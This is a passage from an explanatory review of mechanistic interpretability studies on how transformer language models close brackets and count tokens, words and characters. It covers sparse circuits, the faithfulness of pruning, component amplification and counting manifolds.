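| Dyck-(1,2) | 1 | 1 | 16 | 100% | yes |
| Dyck-(1,3) | 1 | 1 | 16 | 100% | no |
| Dyck-(1,4) | 1 | 2 | 256 | 98.3% | yes |
| Dyck-(1,12) | 4 | 2 | 256 | 97.4% | yes |

Dyck-(1,3) has a short program, which is the program for Dyck-(1,4) with the 4 in its first rule changed to a 3. The network for Dyck-(1,3) made no errors in the tests and was the same size as the one for Dyck-(1,2). The failure on Dyck-(1,3) therefore can't mean that the task has no short program or that the network doesn't generalize. The network may have learned a more complicated solution, or it may have used normalization to rescale its averages, as some hand-written constructions do. The failure on strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0 is less surprising, because C-RASP can't express that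 language.

The test is also harder for networks that don't generalize, because their programs have to match them on strings of up to 150 symbols, including long strings on which the networks give wrong and perhaps erratic answers. Huang and colleagues repeated the first stage of pruning on strings of up to 50 symbols for six networks that were almost perfect at those lengths but failed on longer strings. Three of the six passed the 90% threshold. The other three still matched almost nothing once normalization was constant, so the long strings can't explain every failure. A program that matches a network only at the training lengths also can't explain why the network fails on longer strings.

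A network that needs many connections doesn't necessarily have a tangled mechanism either, since it could spread a simple computation over several heads. To separate the two explanations, researchers could extend D-RASP with an operation for true layer normalization and decompile the failed networks again. If the Dyck-(1,3) network then yielded a short program, its earlier failure would have come from the limits of the method.

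These networks all follow GPT-2's design, with at most four layers and a learned embedding for each absolute position, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues chose absolute positions because the theory of length generalization is best developed for them, but most current language models encode positions differently. The researchers don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program. Parts of one might, but they haven't tested this.

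## Brackets and counting in language models trained on code and text

Each network discussed so far learned a single exact task. Language models also have to close brackets and keep counts, but this is a tiny part of predicting code or prose. Most cases in their training data are short and shallow, so a rough method can work well enough. Researchers have looked for such methods in models from small experimental ones to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. All of these models are small or old, so their error rates don't apply to current systems.

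### A small circuit for closing lists

Nearly every weight in an ordinary transformer is nonzero, which makes it hard to isolate the parts behind one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore trained models to predict Python code while forcing most weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Most of the models had eight layers.

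In one of the team's 20 test tasks, the model has to close an unfinished list, using "]" for a flat list such as "[4, 7, 2" and "]]" for a nested one such as "[[4, 7], [2, 5". The model's vocabulary has a separate token for a closing bracket followed by a comma, so the "]" token is unlikely to end a row in the middle of a nested list.

According to Gao and colleagues, the model chooses in three steps:

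1. The embedding of "[" writes to three entries of the residual stream, which serve as bracket detectors.
2. A head in layer 2 adds these entries together in one component of its value vectors. Its queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so its attention is nearly uniform. The head therefore averages the detector over all tokens so far and writes the result to a single entry of the residual stream.
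3. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query and turns it into a yes-or-no signal for "]]".

The last step relies on an attention sink, a learned number b in the denominator of the softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

If all the scores are far below b, the sink gets almost all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. If the scores are far above b, the attention goes to the tokens and the head makes the model more likely to predict "]]". A higher average raises the scores, so the sink acts as a threshold on the average.

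The layer-2 head counts by averaging, like the first layer of the Dyck-1 recognizer, but the published circuit doesn't use closing brackets. The head therefore computes the fraction of tokens that are opening brackets, not depth divided by length. For example, the nested list above has three opening brackets but a depth of only 2. The fraction is good enough for the task as long as nested lists contain more opening brackets than flat ones of similar length.

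### Pruning and ablation

The published circuit has seven nodes and four edges. A node is a single neuron or a single entry that some part of the network reads or writes, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

To find circuits, the researchers gave every node a trainable switch. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data (mean ablation). They trained the switches to leave on as few nodes as possible while keeping the cross-entropy on the task at 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the correct answer. On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead ablated only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the tasks dropped severely.

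After pruning, the researchers spent about a day on each circuit they studied in detail, removing more nodes that made little difference. To get the bracket circuit down to seven nodes, they also left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, and rescaled two values to compensate.

They justified this by showing that the omitted parts were largely redundant. Layer 3, for example, writes to the same entry as the averaging head. Setting that contribution to zero raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the layer-2 contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007, about four fifths less. A similar replacement for the final MLP also avoided about four fifths of the increase. The four-edge diagram is therefore a close but incomplete description of what the model does.

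The circuit is also less isolated than its size suggests. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

### Two failures that the circuit predicts

The share of opening brackets depends on the length of the context as well as on nesting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model chooses "]]" whenever the share exceeds 0.075:

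| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Share | Choice | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ]] |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched "[" | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ] |

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error. They got the model to close a flat list with "]]" by adding a code comment with unmatched opening brackets. On long nested lists, the model wrongly predicted "]", and this error closely followed the decline of the averaged value. The dilution error occurred in the full model as well as the pruned circuit, so pruning didn't cause it.

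Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they average too, but the evidence is weaker than for the sparse model because the researchers didn't trace the same circuit in the dense models. They could have failed for another reason, such as having seen few long lists in training.

A network can use averaging and still avoid this failure. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a network trained on Dyck-(1,4) compares the bracket shares with the start token's share, which shrinks at the same rate. The sparse model instead compares a shrinking average with a threshold that doesn't shrink.

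The circuit is therefore a heuristic for telling flat lists from nested ones, not a recognizer for a Dyck language. It ignores bracket order and cannot reject invalid strings. If closing brackets contribute nothing, completed lists should also cause errors. A file containing "a = [1]" and then "b = [2" has two opening brackets, so the circuit should misclassify it as a nested list of the same length. Testing this would show whether the parts of the network outside the circuit correct for closed lists.

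### Whether pruning changes the explanation

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the pruning on two-layer models trained on short stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, but some circuits worked differently from the model they came from.

One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the original model, a head attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so its attention was uniform. It still solved the task because the remaining value entries responded strongly to names and only weakly to other words. Pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsensical version of the task, where the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit was right more than 95% of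 the time but needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

Another test checked whether pruned circuits worked on new kinds of sentence. The researcher pruned a model 100 times on sentences about two people of opposite gender, where the model had to choose the pronoun for the first person. Seventy-seven runs reached the target loss. Many of their circuits chose the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of these same-gender sentences.

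These results are a reason for caution about the bracket circuit, because it also depends on uniform attention. However, Gao and colleagues described the averaging head's queries and keys directly, and the failures they predicted occurred in the unpruned model. A head that located the current list's open brackets probably wouldn't make those errors. The replication also fixed the removed nodes at zero instead of at their average values, and the researcher suspects that averages might have given more faithful circuits.

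Neither method is as strict as causal scrubbing, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge their circuits don't fully pass that test. In a comment on the replication, another researcher suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate. Redwood's researchers had proposed something similar for their bracket classifier.

### Many components that vote on the closing brackets

Larger dense models seem to rely on many components at once. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied bracket errors in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, all released between 2019 and 2023: four sizes of GPT-2, Llama2-7b, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

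Each prompt ends with a three-digit number inside one to four nested function calls, and the model has to close all of them. The models have a single token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so they have to choose among four tokens. All seven models scored 100% with one or two brackets, but most did poorly with three or four. Every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four.

Rai and colleagues looked only at what each attention head and MLP neuron contributes directly to the final prediction. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it gave the correct token the highest score among the four options.

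For a given number of calls, the correct answer is always the same. A head that favours ")))" on every prompt is therefore 100% accurate with three calls, although it counts nothing. For this reason, Rai and colleagues classified a component's mechanism as "sound" only if it was at least 70% accurate for more than one number of calls. Few heads met this standard:

| Model | Heads in total | Accurate for one number of calls | Two | Three | All four |
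|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The term "sound" overstates the accuracy of a head that may be wrong for two of the four numbers. The exception is a head near the end of CodeLlama that was almost 100% accurate for all four, while the full model averaged 96%. The head attended mainly to the name of the first function whose bracket was still open, which is the bottom of the stack, whereas stack-like attention falls on the top.

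That attention pattern doesn't explain how the head distinguishes the four cases. With a causal mask, the vector at the first function name can't contain information about the calls that follow it. The differences in the head's output must therefore come from how much attention it gives that name or what it copies from other tokens. The prompts were also so uniform that each additional call made them longer, so a head could have used length instead of counting brackets.

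Individual neurons are more limited. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a multiplier that depends on the input, so it can promote one set of tokens when the multiplier is positive and another set when it is negative. One neuron in CodeLlama had an average multiplier of −1.04 with one call, which promoted ")", and 1.29 with four calls, which promoted "))))". But a positive multiplier also promoted ")))", which is the wrong answer for four calls.

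Rai and colleagues call this "noisy promotion" and found it throughout the models. They counted a token as promoted if its score was at least half of the component's highest score for any token. Some components usually promoted the correct token, but almost none promoted a token only when it was correct. The model's answer comes from adding up the outputs of many unselective components, and errors occur when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones.

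### Strengthening the reliable heads

To test this explanation, Rai and colleagues ranked the components by how many different call counts they handled, then by how reliably they promoted the correct token. They multiplied the outputs of the top components by a factor between 1.1 and 2, which they chose using separate examples. They used the same heads for every prompt and at every position.

Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on the versions of the task with three and four brackets. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on all four versions, except GPT-2 Small with four brackets. Strengthening neurons helped little, especially in the smaller models.

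The results depended on which heads were strengthened. Rai and colleagues also selected heads by activation patching, which measures how much an answer changes when a head's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. Strengthening these heads worked in the larger models but not in the three smallest. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten heads chosen for reliability raised accuracy to about 100%, but adding five heads that act at earlier positions reduced it to 4%. These five heads take part in the computation but don't write the final answer, so strengthening them probably disrupts the parts of the model that depend on them.

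In Pythia, either of two separate sets of four heads was enough to bring the model to about 100%, so neither set is its only bracket mechanism.

The improvement shows that even models that always failed contained components with useful information about the answer. It is weaker evidence that interference from other components caused the errors, because amplifying the reliable components should also help if their contribution was just too weak. A more direct test would be to weaken the unreliable components and leave the reliable ones unchanged.

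The method had little effect on other programming tasks. Rai and colleagues strengthened 20 heads in three models and tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. CodeLlama solved one fewer problem, Pythia one more and Llama2 nine more. The researchers note that their uniform bracket prompts may exaggerate how well the method works.

### Repeated words

Similar questions arise when language models count words. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models how often "apple" occurs in a list of ten apples. The models were small versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, both released in 2024. They gave these answers:

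| Model | Ten apples, with spaces (correct: 10) | Ten apples, with commas (10) | Nine apples and a banana (9) | Ten different words (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Every word in these lists was a single token, so the errors don't come from how the models split words. The models' attention was also about as spread out with the banana as without it, which counts against the idea that attention concentrates on a few of the repeated words.

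Venkatesh then trained linear probes on the vector at the last token to predict the number of apples. In Llama 1B, the probes explained more than 99% of the variation at every layer after the embedding, including the layers where the wrong answer emerged. They also did well in the other models, although less consistently. Venkatesh concludes that these models count correctly and that a later step prevents the count from reaching the output.

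The probes don't fully support this conclusion. Venkatesh trained them on 13 lists with 3 to 15 apples and no other words. Each additional apple moves the last token one position further along, so a probe could have read the length of the prompt instead of the number of apples. A better test would use lists of the same length with different numbers of apples, as in the histogram task. For nine apples and a banana, Qwen 3B answered 10, the number of words in the list, which suggests that the difference between counting apples and counting words matters.

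### Removing the layer that writes the wrong number

Venkatesh used the logit lens to find where the wrong answer appeared. In the three models that miscounted ten apples, a late MLP, at 85% to 93% of the model's depth, settled it. To test whether these MLPs caused the errors, Venkatesh removed the relevant MLP's output in Llama 1B. In Llama 3B, one test replaced the MLP's output with its average on lists of different words. The models then gave these answers:

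| Apples in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 1B, MLP output removed | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3B, MLP output replaced by average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In Llama 1B, the MLP affects the answer, but removing it corrects no errors and makes the one correct answer wrong. Just before this MLP, the logit lens gave 12 for every list length tested from 8 to 15. Any correct count present at that point wasn't yet affecting the output, so it is misleading to say that the MLP overwrites a correct answer the model was about to give.

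The evidence is better for Llama 3B. When the MLP's output was replaced, the model's answers were within one of the correct count for every list in the table, and it no longer answered 14 for ten apples. Without the MLP's interference, some information related to the count therefore reached the model's output. As with the probes, this information could be the length of the list.

The wrong answers also depended on format. In Llama 3B, separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars restored the correct answer, and the late MLP then pushed away from 14 instead of towards it. Two of five phrasings of the question led to the correct answer. The paper gives conflicting results for Qwen 1.5B, which answered correctly with commas in the main comparison but failed with every separator in a later test.

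Llama 1B output 8 for lists of ten identical words or letters. It correctly output 10 for ten copies of "1" or "0", but output 9 for ten copies of "7". The model therefore doesn't have a counting method that works on every repeated token. Venkatesh cites Datta and colleagues (2026), who reported that models that miscount letters in a word encode the correct count early and suppress it in later layers.

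### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a counting task that Claude 3.5 Haiku does well. In text with a fixed maximum line width, the model has to predict where each line ends. It receives tokens, not characters, and isn't told the width. If the maximum is 50 characters, the line already has 42 and the next word needs ten, the model should start a new line. They tested widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

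The model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. A linear probe after an early layer explained 98.5% of the variation in the number of characters so far. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. This representation is more complicated than a single value that grows with the count, although the probe result would fit that simpler form.

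Storing counts along a curve lets attention find matching values, which is also why Yao and colleagues stored depth as an angle in their hand-written generator. The model can rotate one set of vectors so that each count points in the same direction as a chosen partner. A curve also keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without needing very large numbers for long lines.

The model uses several "boundary heads" for this comparison. Each one aligns a character count with a slightly larger line width and attends to the previous line break when the two match. A single head can't reliably determine the space left, since one gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but heads with different offsets together separate all the relevant values. Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word occupy almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary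 can largely separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

Many heads also work together to produce the initial count. Each important head in the first layer attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over more recent ones. The attention on the line break therefore indicates how many tokens have followed it, as attention on the start token does in the hand-written counting algorithms. The heads multiply this number by the average token length, about four characters, and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads together explained 93% of the variation in the count, and 11 heads from the first two layers explained 97%.

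### Changing the count and misleading the heads

Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's representation of the count to test whether the model uses this curve. They took a prompt with 42 characters in the current line, subtracted the average vector for that count and added the average vector for another. Changing only the curve's six dimensions altered the model's prediction of a line break. Removing those dimensions greatly increased the loss where the next token was a line break but had little effect elsewhere. They also removed random sets of six dimensions as a comparison.

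This is stronger evidence than the repeated-word study, because the researchers could set the internal count and observe a predictable change in behaviour. Their early attempts also show why a good probe isn't enough. They made little progress with probes and patching because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They found better candidates only after studying features from a sparse dictionary, a method similar to the sparse autoencoders described earlier.

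They also used their explanation to find inputs that mislead the model. Some counting heads attend to "@@" as well as to line breaks, probably because "@@" marks a new section in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the model still usually predicted the line break. A few strings, mostly ones associated with code, disrupted the prediction substantially. The more a string diverted the counting heads' attention, the more the probability of a line break tended to change.

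The explanation leaves out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up with publicly available models, found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks. Sparse features in these models also respond to particular ranges of positions in a line. Automatically generated descriptions of the features often missed their role in counting, so a search based on those descriptions could overlook the mechanism.
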